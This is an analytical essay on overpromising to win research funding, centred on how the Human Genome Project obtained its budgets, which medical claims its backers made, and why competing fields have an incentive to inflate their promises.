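# Overpromising to Win Research Funding, from the Human Genome Project to Later Moonshots

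## The Human Genome Project and the promises attached to it

In research funding, overpromising means claiming that a project's benefits will be larger, come sooner or be more certain than the evidence at the time supports. Large programs are prone to it because their backers must ask for money many years before they have results. A well-known case is the Human Genome Project, the public program that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy led it in the United States. The project finished early and cost roughly what its planners had estimated. But scientists and politicians had also promised that it would transform medicine, and it is much harder to judge whether that promise was kept.

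### Genes, variants and disease

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases and written A, C, G and T. The human genome has about three billion bases. Sequencing a genome means working out the order of its bases, called its sequence. A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a functional molecule, usually a protein. Humans have about 20,000 genes.

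Any two people's genomes differ at very roughly three million places, according to Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project*, a history of how federal agencies took up the project between 1986 and 1990. An alternative sequence at one of these places is called a variant, or a gene variant if it falls within a gene. Most variants have no detectable effect.

In a single-gene disease such as cystic fibrosis, faults in one gene are enough to cause the illness. Because the faulty gene and the illness are inherited together, researchers can look for the gene by checking which known landmarks along the chromosomes the sick members of a family have inherited and the healthy ones have not. A landmark that is repeatedly inherited with the disease probably lies close to the gene. Researchers found the cystic fibrosis gene this way in 1989.

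Common diseases such as heart disease, diabetes and most cancers do not follow this pattern. They run in families to some degree, but many variants contribute to the risk, along with diet, smoking, age and luck. *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* (Sturdy, 2025), a study of genomics in British healthcare, notes that researchers in the 1990s already assumed that most of these variants had fairly small effects. Family studies are poor at finding such variants because many healthy people carry them and many patients do not.

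Geneticists developed the genome-wide association study, or GWAS, for this problem. It compares the DNA of large groups of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of positions across the genome. Suppose that at one position 30 percent of the DNA copies from patients have an A, against 25 percent of the copies from the healthy group. The odds of finding an A are then about 0.43 among patients and 0.33 among the others, a ratio of about 1.3. With so many positions to test, chance alone would produce thousands of differences that pass the usual one-in-twenty standard of significance. Researchers therefore set a far stricter standard, and they need thousands of participants to meet it. Even a solid result identifies only a region of the genome, because variants that sit close together tend to be inherited together, and the variant the study detects may just be near the one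 that affects the disease.

An early large example was the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which brought together more than 50 British research groups. As Sturdy recounts, the consortium compared patients who had one of seven common diseases with blood donors and with people followed since birth in a long-running study. In June 2007 it reported 24 places in the genome with a strong statistical link to one or another of the diseases, though the added risk at each was small. This was four years after the Human Genome Project ended and seven years after the most famous promises about what it would do for common disease.

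### From the first proposals to the finished sequence

Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, convened the first serious discussion of sequencing the whole human genome at a workshop in May 1985. Charles DeLisi, who ran health and environmental research at the Department of Energy, took up the idea independently at the end of that year, and his department held a workshop in Santa Fe in March 1986. That June, at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, the Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert estimated that sequencing the genome would cost about $3 billion, at a dollar a base.

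Congress funded genome research at both agencies from fiscal 1988, after a fight over who should lead the work and whether it would deprive other biology of funding. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the first head of the NIH effort, regarded those early years as preparation and, according to Cook-Deegan, thought the project should officially begin with fiscal 1991. That fiscal year began on October 1, 1990, the starting date given in the *Human Genome Project Timeline* of the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that grew out of Watson's office. The plan allowed 15 years for the project.

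On June 26, 2000, the international consortium of sequencing centers announced a working draft. It covered about 90 percent of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps, according to NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project*. The consortium announced completion on April 14, 2003, more than two years ahead of schedule. By then the sequence covered 92 percent of the genome, with fewer than 400 gaps. Another figure in circulation, 99 percent, is also correct, but only for the regions that contain genes. "Finished" meant fewer than one error in 10,000 letters and no gaps except where the methods of the day could not read the DNA reliably. A later consortium filled the remaining gaps in 2022.

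The project's cost is usually given as $3 billion, which is a fair figure for the whole program but not for the price of one human sequence. Congress was told at the outset that the project would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and end by 2005. The final bill was $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), the press release that announced the result. The yearly figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Human Genome Project Funding* add up to about $3.8 billion for fiscal 1988 to 2003, but that sum is not adjusted for inflation, includes three years before the formal start, and leaves out what other countries spent. The department describes human sequencing as a small fraction of the budget, which also paid for work on yeast, worms, flies and mice, new machines and software, and research on ethics and law.

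### The technical goal and the mission claims

A technical goal is a result that a program can produce itself and that other people can check. The Human Genome Project's technical goals were unusually clear. As the work ended, three of its managers, Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, listed the targets alongside the results in *The Human Genome Project*. Two of the targets were to sequence 95 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome with 99.99 percent accuracy, and to be able to sequence 500 million bases a year at 25 cents each. The centers beat both, and anyone with access to the data and the accounts could have confirmed it.

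A mission claim is the larger benefit that backers offer as the reason to fund a project. Cook-Deegan found that advocates had "sold" the Human Genome Project by saying it would speed the fight against disease, keep the United States ahead in biotechnology, add to national prestige, and stand for centuries as a cultural achievement. Before NIH picked him to run its program, Watson had made the appeal at a congressional hearing. Time's *The Gene Hunt* reported that he spoke of "an extraordinary potential for human betterment" and urged Congress to act at once.

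The best-known mission claims came later, at the White House ceremony for the working draft in June 2000. In *Remarks on the Completion of the First Survey of the Human Genome*, Clinton (2000) said genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases." He said that in coming years doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. He added that it was even conceivable that our grandchildren would know cancer "only as a constellation of stars." British prime minister Tony Blair joined by satellite and announced a revolution in medicine whose implications "far surpass even the discovery of antibiotics" (White House, *Remarks by the President*, 2000).

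Clinton's speech also contained a technical promise. He said that researchers would complete a virtually error-free version of the sequence in under three years, in time for the 50th anniversary of the double helix, and the consortium did so with days to spare. The medical promise, by contrast, had no date beyond "coming years" and no measure of what would count as a revolution, so nobody could have declared it broken in any particular year.

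The scientists on the platform spoke in much the same way as Clinton. Francis Collins, who led the public project, called advances in medicine "the real reason for doing this work." Craig Venter, whose company Celera Genomics had sequenced the genome in competition with the public project, saw "at least the potential" to bring cancer deaths to zero within the lifetimes of those present, according to the White House transcript. Some of what Clinton said was plainly a joke, such as the remark that Blair's baby son had just gained 25 years of life expectancy. But NHGRI's timeline lists notes from Collins to Clinton among the documents of the day, which suggests that the president was not improvising, though it does not prove that the famous line came from Collins. The occasion was also partly an appeal for funds. Clinton called for "sustained and vigorous support" for the research to come, and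 Venter said that new treatments would require continued public investment.

Some critics think the medical claims never belonged to the project. Emmert-Streib, Dehmer and Yli-Harja (2017), in *Lessons from the Human Genome Project*, compare the sequence to a hammer, a general-purpose tool that other people can use. If a later experiment yields a treatment, they argue, the credit should go to whoever designed the experiment. This is partly right, since a sequence is not a drug and the project's formal plans did not commit it to producing one. But if the project deserves no credit for later cures, its backers should not have cited those cures as a reason to fund it, at least not without saying how much other work would have to succeed first. Emmert-Streib and colleagues accept this, and ask scientists to resist the temptation to advertise.

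### Overpromising, honest error and lying

A claim is an overpromise if it went well beyond the evidence available when the speaker made it, even if it later comes true by luck. A forecast that fitted the evidence but failed is an honest error.

The test also does not depend on what the speaker believed. People who overpromise may be lying, but they may instead be enthusiasts who have talked themselves and each other into confidence. Sturdy holds that the medical promises of 2000 rested on deeply held hopes, and nothing in the speeches suggests otherwise. Even a speaker who is sincere, and so not lying, can be faulted for overpromising, because the people who pay for the research need to know how strong the evidence is.

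From 1985 on, scientists told one another and the government that sequencing the human genome had become technically feasible. Cook-Deegan points out that this was still not true in 1990. It would have been more accurate to say that the remaining problems looked like ones engineers could solve without a conceptual breakthrough. That claim would have been reasonable, and it turned out to be correct, but scientists used the shorter one because it made a better sound bite.

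In 1987, scientists predicted that a complete physical map of the genome was a few years off and that sequencing would cost "only a few pennies a base." Both predictions were clearly wrong by the time Cook-Deegan wrote. The price did not fall to about nine cents a finished base until 2002. Whether the scientists overpromised or simply erred depends on what a careful person could have concluded in 1987, and people will disagree about that. Cook-Deegan did not think anyone had seriously misled Congress about the technical side. The agencies had published a five-year plan with specific goals, so Congress could check the agencies' progress against them.

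Clinton overpromised when he said flatly that genome science will revolutionize the treatment of most or all diseases, whatever medicine went on to achieve. In June 2000, geneticists had a good record with single-gene diseases. For common diseases, they had found a handful of variants that sharply raised the risk of certain strongly familial forms, and they had a theory about how to find the rest. Earlier attempts to compare patients with healthy people had failed because the maps weren't detailed enough, and the first convincing large-scale demonstration of the method came seven years later. The evidence in 2000 justified hope for a revolution in the treatment of some diseases.

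The hedged statements, which say that something is "conceivable" or that there is "at least the potential" for it, are hard to refute because, taken literally, they commit the speaker to very little. An audience is likely to hear a much stronger claim. Even so, these statements are weaker evidence of overpromising than the flat predictions, and quoting them without the hedge would be unfair.

Sturdy argues that a promise is not only a forecast but also a commitment that draws in supporters, coordinates the work of many people and directs money. A bad promise may therefore leave behind institutes, careers and budgets that were built around it.

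### Drift, and what licenses it

Mission drift occurs when a program's work moves away from the mission claim that won its money. A team that works faithfully on a disease for 20 years and cures nobody has failed, but it has not drifted. Researchers who drop one approach to diabetes for a better one have not drifted, because they are still working on diabetes. A new program that openly makes a new case for itself has not drifted either. In 2003, for example, the Department of Energy publicly announced that its next genome program would study microbes for clean energy and the environment, a purpose far from curing cancer.

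Licensing drift occurs when an inflated or vague mission claim makes mission drift defensible or hard to notice. For example, an institute might win money to fight heart disease and then, over ten years, move most of its staff to building databases. If its founders had promised a new drug in trials by the tenth year, any outsider could see the change. But a promise to revolutionize medicine covers many more kinds of work, so the director could describe the databases as the foundation of that revolution, and might well believe it.

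There is little basis for accusing the Human Genome Project of drifting from its plan before 2003, because its centers did the sequencing they had set out to do. The charge is harder to judge for the later research that was presented as serving the same medical goals.

The genome project and the programs that followed its example raise three questions: whether the promises brought in the money, whether anyone kept them, and whether they later served to excuse work that had drifted from its mission. The first question depends on the claims that scientists and officials made between 1985 and 1990, because by the time of the June 2000 speeches Congress had been paying for genome research for more than a decade.

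## How the Human Genome Project won its funding

Supporters of the Human Genome Project promised medical progress from the start, but competition between two federal agencies probably did more to win the project its first funding. Most of the evidence comes from Cook-Deegan, who interviewed the main participants in 1987 and 1988 and copied papers from their files. In *The Gene Wars*, his 1994 book about the project, he explains that he directed a study of it for Congress and later worked for several months in the NIH genome office. These jobs gave him unusual access and some reason to view the project favorably, but no obvious reason to understate how much medical promises mattered.

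### The Department of Energy moves first

Late in 1985, while reading a draft report on ways to detect inherited mutations in people, Charles DeLisi had the idea of sequencing the entire human genome. The Department of Energy had long been interested in detecting such mutations. A year earlier, it had paid for a meeting on whether new DNA methods could reveal extra mutations among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The scientists there decided that the methods could not, at any scale of effort then feasible. DeLisi's project would be far larger than the work they had considered.

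DeLisi and a colleague, David Smith, worked out their tactics in notes to each other in the last days of December. Smith expected biologists to call the work technical drudgery. DeLisi conceded that there would be some "grind" but replied that the choice was whether to spread it over 30 years or compress it into 10. He expected the project to need $100 million to $150 million a year for somewhat more than a decade. He also suggested that they put their political effort into getting new money rather than arguing about what other research the project might displace. The biologists they had consulted at Los Alamos National Laboratory before Christmas were enthusiastic, and wrote a memo offering benefits to health and technology, and even a reduction in international tension.

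Critics charged that the department was looking for work for its laboratories, and they were largely right. Cook-Deegan concluded from memos and personal notes that DeLisi and Smith set out to establish "a new mission" for the laboratories. DeLisi and his superior, Alvin Trivelpiece, also wanted the department to have the standing in biology that it already had in high-energy physics. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico was worried about the laboratories too, because two in his state worked mainly on nuclear weapons and other defense research. At a meeting in the Capitol on May 2, 1987, he asked, "What happens if peace breaks out?" Donald Fredrickson, a former director of NIH, suggested that the laboratories might work on the human genome. Domenici's staff then helped draft a bill that gave the department the job.

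The Department of Energy gives a scientific reason for its part in the project. *DOE and the HGP* explains that Congress had told the department's predecessor agencies to study genetic damage from radiation, and that a reference sequence of the whole genome came to seem the best way to do so. The department's history partly supports this explanation. According to *The Gene Wars*, the Atomic Energy Commission spent far more on genetics than anyone else did in the years just after the Second World War. But studying mutations hardly required a project of this size, and skeptics thought the department was asking for far more than the task needed.

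The first request for money therefore came at least as much from an agency's desire for a new mission as from any medical need. The agency may still have been right that the project was worth doing.

DeLisi also had his budget before most biologists had agreed to the project. He moved $4.5 million from elsewhere in his 1987 budget, and in the fall of 1986 he negotiated a multiyear plan with the White House Office of Management and Budget, in an agreement dated December 18. His scientific advisory panel did not discuss costs until February 1987. In April the panel recommended that the Department of Energy lead the project, although it had not discussed leadership at its final meeting and two senior members had to canvass the others afterward. At least seven of the 14 members had reservations but went along because NIH seemed to be doing little and they thought the work too important to leave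 undone.

### NIH answers

James Wyngaarden, the director of NIH, learned of the Department of Energy's plan in June 1986, when someone at a meeting in London asked him what he thought of it. He was shocked, and said it was "like the National Bureau of Standards proposing to build the B-2 bomber." By his reckoning, NIH was outspending the department by a hundred to one in the relevant fields. But NIH's researchers disagreed about the project, and he did not want to get too far ahead of them.

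Ruth Kirschstein, who ran the NIH institute that paid for most basic genetics research, wanted to protect small grants for questions that scientists chose themselves. Her staff went through existing grants and found $313 million for work that involved mapping or sequencing, including $90 million for work on humans. She argued that NIH was already acting aggressively, but leading molecular biologists took her to mean that NIH saw no need to do more.

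NIH first received genome money through the annual budget process. The Reagan administration usually proposed unrealistically low NIH budgets, and Congress raised them. To find out what NIH actually wanted, the appropriations committees, which set each program's spending, asked the director what he would do with each additional $100 million. In early 1987 Wyngaarden, then the director, put $30 million for genome research in the fifth $100 million and another $15 million in the eleventh. In May, James Watson asked for $30 million at an informal briefing for committee members that was mainly about AIDS. The House voted $30 million and the Senate $6 million. They split the difference at $18 million, and general budget cuts reduced that to $17.2 million. Reagan signed the bill in December 1987.

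Two months later a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended a special genome program at $200 million a year. This helped Wyngaarden inside NIH, where Kirschstein and Watson were urging incompatible approaches on him. He sided with Watson, set up a separate genome office and put Watson in charge. The recommendation also helped Wyngaarden in Congress. NIH had asked for $28 million for fiscal 1989, and William Natcher, who chaired the House subcommittee, asked how that fitted with the recommended $200 million. Wyngaarden could reply that larger requests would follow. Congress granted the $28 million.

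For fiscal 1990 NIH's request stood at $62 million when it left the White House budget review. The president's published budget then asked for $100 million, apparently because officials had shared out money left over from other programs. The committees worked from the lower figure and appropriated $59.5 million. Cook-Deegan gives the early budgets as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | NIH appropriation | Department of Energy request |
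|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 17.2 | 12 |
| 1989 | 28 | 18 |
| 1990 | 59.5 | 28 |

He put the two agencies' combined budget for 1990 at $87 million, less than half of what the National Research Council committee had recommended.

Both NIH and the Department of Energy wanted to lead. Domenici's bill would have put the secretary of energy in charge, and senators friendlier to NIH negotiated a version with joint leadership. After the Senate passed a bill by 88 to 1, the two agencies signed an agreement to cooperate, mainly to stop Congress from imposing a structure on them. Their rivalry seems to have brought in money, though many people at the time thought it wasteful. Cook-Deegan judged that without the push from the Department of Energy, NIH "almost certainly" would not have reacted as strongly or as quickly. DeLisi went further, saying that the program happened at his department "because it could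 not have happened at another agency," according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Program*. That is harder to believe, given how soon NIH overtook the department. By 1991 NIH had $87 million of the $135 million joint budget, according to *DOE's Genome Project Comes of Age*, a news article from that period.

### How the planners arrived at $200 million

Scientists who planned the project considered what Congress would notice as well as what the work would cost. At a lunch in Santa Fe in January 1987, David Padwa, who had helped found an agricultural biotechnology company, said a budget had to be at least $50 million to $100 million a year to get the attention of Congress, but small enough not to threaten other research.

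DeLisi's advisory panel considered the question on February 5 and 6. It had asked Leroy Hood, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology whose laboratory built sequencing machines, to prepare the estimates. Hood's plane was late on the second morning, and while the others waited, they discussed what they could do with $20 million to $40 million a year, the most they thought politically feasible. Hood arrived with handwritten notes listing the technologies they would need and their costs, which totaled $200 million to $300 million a year.

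After a shocked silence, someone asked whether such a sum was possible. Hood responded by asking whether the budget would drive the vision or the vision would drive the budget. The panel settled on $200 million. Charles Cantor, another member, defended the higher figure, arguing that too low a budget would force scientists into promises they could not keep. His argument was reasonable, but it also supported asking for five to ten times as much as the panel had been discussing an hour earlier.

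The National Research Council committee reached the same number by a different procedure. David Botstein, a geneticist who had been skeptical of the project, drew up options of $50 million, $100 million and $200 million a year. The cheapest would finish in 2025 and the most expensive in 2000. Watson objected that people who wanted to seem reasonable would pick the middle option, and he proposed adding a crash program at $500 million. The members then went around the table twice and settled on about $200 million. They allocated $60 million to ten research centers, $60 million to grants and technology, $55 million to construction and equipment in the early years, and $25 million to administration and shared services.

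A third group, convened by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated $47 million for the first year, rising to $228 million over five years. Its staff considered any estimate beyond two years highly suspect.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because the groups were not independent. Few people had run relevant laboratories, they talked to one another constantly, and Hood advised all three groups. The groups also used the same basic method of guessing how many people could work productively on each task. Cook-Deegan called the results "highly subjective intuitions." Still, the cost estimate was not an overpromise. The planners used $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion, as their guide, and the project cost slightly less than that in 1991 dollars.

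### What the scientists promised

Cook-Deegan thought medical progress was the safest of the four selling points he identified, provided that people understood it as a promise of tools and knowledge. His example was sickle cell anemia. Scientists had known since 1949 that a defect in hemoglobin caused the disease, but they still had no cure. Even so, illness and death from it had fallen severalfold, partly because knowledge of the mechanism had guided many small improvements in treatment.

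He was less convinced by the rest. If Congress wanted economic returns from biotechnology, it could have paid directly for instruments, fermentation or protein engineering, where American industry was weaker. A successful project would add to national prestige, but so do Olympic gold medals, which the government does not pay for. People might someday count the sequence among the great cultural achievements, but that depended on how they used it, which nobody could know in advance.

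The medical statements varied considerably in strength. Renato Dulbecco, a Nobel laureate, gave the idea its first wide audience with an article in Science on March 7, 1986. To learn more about cancer, he wrote, "we must now concentrate on the cellular genome." He wanted a normal sequence that researchers could use as a standard for measuring the changes in tumors. He presented this as a way to study cancer and did not say whether or when it would lead to a cure.

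Walter Gilbert supplied the most memorable phrase in a memo of May 1985, when he called the complete sequence "the grail of human genetics" and an "incomparable tool for the investigation of every aspect of human function." In the same memo, he wrote that all possible information about human structure would be revealed "but not understood," and that he expected the last 90 percent of the sequence to be the least informative. In March 1989, Time quoted him calling the project "the Holy Grail of biology," without those qualifications.

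Watson told a congressional hearing in April 1988 that the sequence would be "the ultimate tool for understanding ourselves at the molecular level." A year later he said in Time that "in large measure, our fate is in our genes." The evidence didn't support so strong a claim for most common diseases, and the claim made the sequence sound more useful than it was likely to be. Norman Anderson, a biologist who had proposed a genome program in 1985, had gone further at a workshop that Domenici held in August 1987, saying the project might reveal what causes about 2,500 diseases "at one shot." Even if it did, treatments for those diseases could still be decades away.

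Daniel Koshland, the editor of Science, came closest to promising relief from common illness. In an editorial of October 13, 1989, he named manic depression, Alzheimer's, schizophrenia and heart disease, and wrote that the costs and pain of mental illness "cry out for an early solution that involves prevention, not caretaking." Many of the mentally ill were homeless, he said, and continuing to warehouse or neglect them was like buying iron lungs for polio victims at the expense of work on a vaccine. He warned against "the immorality of omission," meaning the failure to use a great new technology to help the poor and the sick. He also argued that $200 million a year was cost-effective, since the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had spent $120 million in four years on one disease.

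Koshland overpromised. He acknowledged that these illnesses probably involved many genes and would be even harder to unravel than cystic fibrosis, but he gave no reason to think that a sequence would soon lead to prevention. By making the comparison with polio, he assumed that something like a vaccine was within reach. His appeal to homelessness was also unlucky, because one proposal in the 1990 budget negotiations would have taken $12 million from the genome program to help pay for services for the homeless.

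The promises continued after the project officially began. In *The Human Genome Initiative*, Sinsheimer (1991) wrote that the work would expose "and hopefully, alleviate" the genetic flaws behind "so much misery and suffering." In October 1996, when Congress had been funding genome research for nine years, Eric Lander, who directed a large sequencing center, published a forecast in *Science* that included powerful new tools for studying how cancer begins and progresses. MIT News summarized his article as predicting "dramatic consequences for understanding life and curing disease."

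### The scientists who objected

At the Cold Spring Harbor meeting of June 1986, where Gilbert gave his $3 billion estimate, most of the molecular biologists disliked the idea. Botstein urged them to accept the goal, if they must, without giving away "our ability to decide what is important." He feared that young researchers would become "indentured" to mindless sequencing, and the audience applauded. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore thought sequencing the genome would take 100 years. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that this would have been about right if the technology had stayed as it was in 1985.

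Botstein, Baltimore and their allies objected mainly to the cost, the method and the loss of control over research. Few seem to have disputed the medical promises. Younger scientists did worry about the technical promises. According to *The Gene Wars*, they complained that policymakers who listened to Gilbert would hold them to impossible goals, far beyond anything they had done so far.

Supporters won over many skeptics by changing the project. DeLisi's early plans gave little space to organisms other than humans or to maps of inherited landmarks, which geneticists needed to find disease genes. The National Research Council committee included both and postponed most of the sequencing until better machines were available. Its final report was unanimous, although the committee had deliberately included doubters such as Botstein. They became easier to persuade after Gilbert resigned to start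 a company that would sell genome data, as several members had found that his forceful advocacy provoked resistance.

Others continued to oppose the project. In 1990 Martin Rechsteiner of the University of Utah began a letter-writing campaign against it, Michael Syvanen of the University of California at Davis organized another over computer networks, and Bernard Davis and colleagues at Harvard Medical School published a letter of opposition in *Science*. In *Yes, It Bureaucratizes, Politicizes Research*, Bernard Davis complained that the program had come from an administrator in the Department of Energy rather than from geneticists with a pressing need. He also saw little reason to explore in detail the more than 95 percent of the genome that had no recognized function.

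Elke Jordan, the first person Watson hired, recalls in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project* so much hostile mail that she wrote a standard reply. The criticism had little effect on Congress. Mervis's *On Capitol Hill* reports that a prominent senator attacked one of the project's critics at a Senate hearing that July.

### "New" money and money for ethics

Biologists argued most angrily over whether the genome project took money from other research. Supporters said it attracted new funds, while opponents said the money came out of ordinary grants. The staff of Kirschstein's institute privately estimated that about $5 million of the first $17.2 million came from existing budgets and the rest was new.

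Cook-Deegan thought the distinction was an illusion. Congress had not set aside money that would disappear without the genome project. The money would probably have gone to NIH anyway, and Wyngaarden largely decided what NIH asked for. The argument was about priorities within NIH. By 1990 the genome program took just under 1 percent of the agency's budget, and biologists could reasonably disagree about whether that money would have been better spent on several hundred more ordinary grants.

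Paul Berg, a Nobel laureate who had helped run the Cold Spring Harbor discussion, made a sharper criticism in a commentary on Cook-Deegan's study. He wrote that planners had acted as if extra appropriations would cover the project, although nobody had explicitly assured them of this. When money for other biomedical research ran short, they had no plan. Berg did not think the genome budget had caused the shortage. But the talk of new money was a kind of overpromise to other scientists, and it left them feeling cheated.

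Watson made a more concrete promise about ethics. Members of Congress worried that employers and insurers would use genetic tests to discriminate, and some feared an increase in abortions. At the 1988 press conference announcing his appointment, Watson said that NIH should spend part of its genome money on the ethical implications of the work. That December he told an audience that scientists had to be candid about possible abuses, because "we certainly don't want to mislead Congress." His advisory committee set the share at 3 percent, or about $1.8 million of the 1990 appropriation.

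At a Senate hearing on November 9, 1989, Al Gore praised this commitment and asked the Department of Energy's witness whether his agency had made a similar one. When the witness said no, Gore strongly suggested that it should, and the department started its own program within weeks. Jordan, who gives the NIH share as 5 percent, thinks the decision changed the debate immediately, because people who had been sending complaints began sending grant applications. The historian Ernest May, in another commentary on Cook-Deegan's study, also thought that Watson had removed a political obstacle. NIH could deliver a fixed share of its budget itself, which it could not do with a cure, and Congress could check whether it had.

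### Did promises of cures win the money?

Cook-Deegan found that no disease groups championed the Human Genome Project as others had fought for research on cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's or AIDS. This suggests that hopes of a cure did not drive the appropriations, since patient groups would have been the obvious people to campaign for them. The Alliance for Aging Research and a few other organizations gave strong support in 1989, but by then the agencies already had their budgets. Disease charities saw the value of genetics but did not campaign publicly for the whole genome. The Hereditary Disease Foundation had coordinated the search that located the Huntington's gene on chromosome 4 in 1983, and the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation was spending heavily on its own disease.

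Appropriations committee staff told Cook-Deegan that the genome budget had not been highly contentious. It was one of thousands of decisions, and they had few strong memories of it. This is evidence against the idea that grand promises won Congress over, but it is weaker than it seems. A promise that everyone accepts does not cause an argument either, and the project's medical value may already have seemed obvious.

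Reagan signed the NIH part of the 1988 appropriation four months before Watson spoke at the April 1988 hearing. Time nevertheless reported that Watson "mesmerized" the hearing and that Congress then "promptly allocated" more than $31 million, which was apparently the 1988 appropriation. Koshland's editorial appeared after the 1990 fiscal year had begun. Gilbert and Dulbecco made their claims early enough to matter, but mainly reached other scientists and magazine readers. Cook-Deegan observed that most scientists' policy statements had little effect on the members of Congress who made the decisions, because those members relied on a few regular advisers and their own staff.

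Economic development probably mattered more than medicine to the two senators who did most for the project. Domenici wanted a future for New Mexico's laboratories. Lawton Chiles of Florida, who chaired the subcommittee that funded NIH, became interested in biotechnology when a constituent told him that altered bacteria might protect orange groves from frost. May also thought local interests in New Mexico, Florida and California were important.

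The medical claims also helped the project win funding. NIH was popular in Congress because of its medical mission, and a genome program with no bearing on health would have had no place at NIH. Jordan recalls that every year's appropriation was "a nail-biter," and that her staff and outside scientists spent much time explaining the project's benefits to congressional and budget officials. People often compared the project with the Superconducting Supercollider, a physics machine that the government canceled in 1993. The genome office could truthfully answer that the project would produce medically useful results at every stage, without having to build an expensive machine first.

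The Human Genome Project needed a believable medical purpose, and the search for the genes behind inherited diseases gave it one. Larger promises, such as curing Alzheimer's, may have made the project better known and its supporters more confident, but there is little sign that Congress would have refused the first $17.2 million without them. The project's leaders had the most trouble persuading other biologists, whom they won over mainly with better maps and a more sensible plan.

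The boldest claims, Francis Collins's dated predictions in 1999 and Clinton's speech in 2000, came too late to win the original funding. Congress still voted the money each year, so these claims may have protected the last few appropriations. Later programs had more to gain from them, because those programs could not offer a finished sequence and would have to seek support for what the sequence might lead to. Finding out whether the claims raised any later budget would take interviews with appropriations staff, like those Cook-Deegan carried out for the project's first years.

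## Why competition for research money rewards large promises

Congress would probably have funded the early genome program without the boldest medical promises, but scientists had reason to make them anyway. Researchers competing for money can often gain more from a large promise than they expect to lose by breaking it. Even when every applicant is sincere, funders who choose whoever promises most will pick optimists more often than cautious people.

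### Legitimacy and credibility

Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that people who promise a new technology need both legitimacy and credibility. They gain legitimacy by offering to solve a problem that people already regard as serious. Credibility means giving others reasons to believe they can solve it, which come from past work, reputation, allies and the support of specialists in the field. Daniel Koshland was seeking legitimacy when he listed Alzheimer's, schizophrenia and heart disease in his editorial for the genome project. The planners who priced machines and counted staff were trying to establish credibility.

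An urgent problem gives more legitimacy to a promise to solve it. Joly describes two common ways to make a problem seem urgent. One is to warn of a race, as European officials do when they say that Europe must invest now or lose its way of life. The other is to treat delay as immoral. In 2004 an American commerce official said that nanotechnology might feed the hungry and enable the blind to see, and asked how choosing to halt it could be "anything other than unethical." Koshland had made much the same argument about the genome 15 years earlier. Both are urgency claims, meaning claims that money or action is worth much more now than later because time is short.

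It is hard for a new research program to have both legitimacy and credibility. Joly and Le Renard (2021) point out in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* that legitimacy rests on novelty, because a new program has to offer something that existing methods do not, but credibility rests on experience, and nobody has much experience with something radically new. Promoters sometimes respond by telling different audiences different things. Joly found that supporters of genetic engineering presented it to investors and patent offices as brand new, but told a worried public that people had always altered the genes of living things. Audiences who heard both accounts had good reason to be suspicious.

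The Human Genome Project drew legitimacy from its mission claims, such as the defeat of cancer, and credibility from its technical goals. This was reasonable as long as people kept the two apart. But a scientist who can show that sequencing will soon cost pennies a base has shown nothing about when anyone will cure Alzheimer's, and a listener who trusts the first claim can easily come to trust the second. Joly also observes that people generally test the smaller projects under a very broad promise rather than the promise itself.

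The evidence for this account comes from case studies, including ones on nuclear reactors and corn in France. They help explain how promises grow, but cannot establish how often they do. Joly and Le Renard hypothesize that promises have become larger in recent decades partly because the public has lost some of its faith in technical progress, so promoters have to work harder.

### How fields outbid one another

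Salter and Salter (2017), in *Controlling new knowledge*, describe an "inflationary spiral" in the competition among scientific fields. Governments and other funders want to know what economic and health benefits their money will bring. Each field therefore has a reason to promise earlier and cheaper benefits than its rivals do, which gives the rivals a reason to make larger promises. A field that fails to deliver needs a new argument for support, which is often another promise.

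A made-up example shows why it is hard to stop fields from inflating their promises. Suppose two fields compete for one program and have equal chances if both are honest. If only one inflates its promises, its chance rises to 60 percent and the other's falls to 40. If both inflate, each has a 50 percent chance again, but both have made promises they probably can't keep. Each field still has a reason to inflate, because doing so raises its chance by ten percentage points whatever the other does.

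Salter and Salter's main case is genomics after the human genome was sequenced. In the 2000s, British official reports complained that the research was reaching patients too slowly. Supporters then promoted bioinformatics, the use of computers to store and analyze biological data, as the step needed to bring the sequence into medical use. In 2014 the British government announced £32 million for it, and the science minister spoke of its potential to "ultimately transform lives." Researchers needed the software because they had far more data than they could analyze. But bioinformatics also gave genomics a new promise when many people were losing patience with the old one, and Salter and Salter doubt that the field would have kept its political support without it.

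They based this on policy documents and 32 interviews with scientists and policymakers in Britain, China and India. These sources are good evidence of how people justified bioinformatics but weaker evidence of a general spiral, since the study did not measure the promises of competing fields over time. The early history of the genome project fits the idea only loosely. The Department of Energy and NIH did compete, but mostly through plans and budgets, and their rivalry did not obviously make the medical promises larger.

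### When inflating a promise pays

A simple comparison captures the incentive for a single applicant. An applicant who cared only about money would inflate a promise when:

(added chance of funding × grant) > (chance of getting caught × time discount × penalty)

The time discount reflects that most people care less about a loss many years away than about the same loss today. At 5 percent a year, a dollar lost in 15 years counts as about 48 cents lost today.

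Suppose, for illustration, that an inflated claim adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning a $10 million grant, and that getting caught would cost the applicant $5 million in future funding.

| | Promise due in 15 years | Milestone due in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of getting caught | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Time discount | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Expected penalty | $0.72 million | about $3.5 million |
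| Does inflating pay? | Yes | No |

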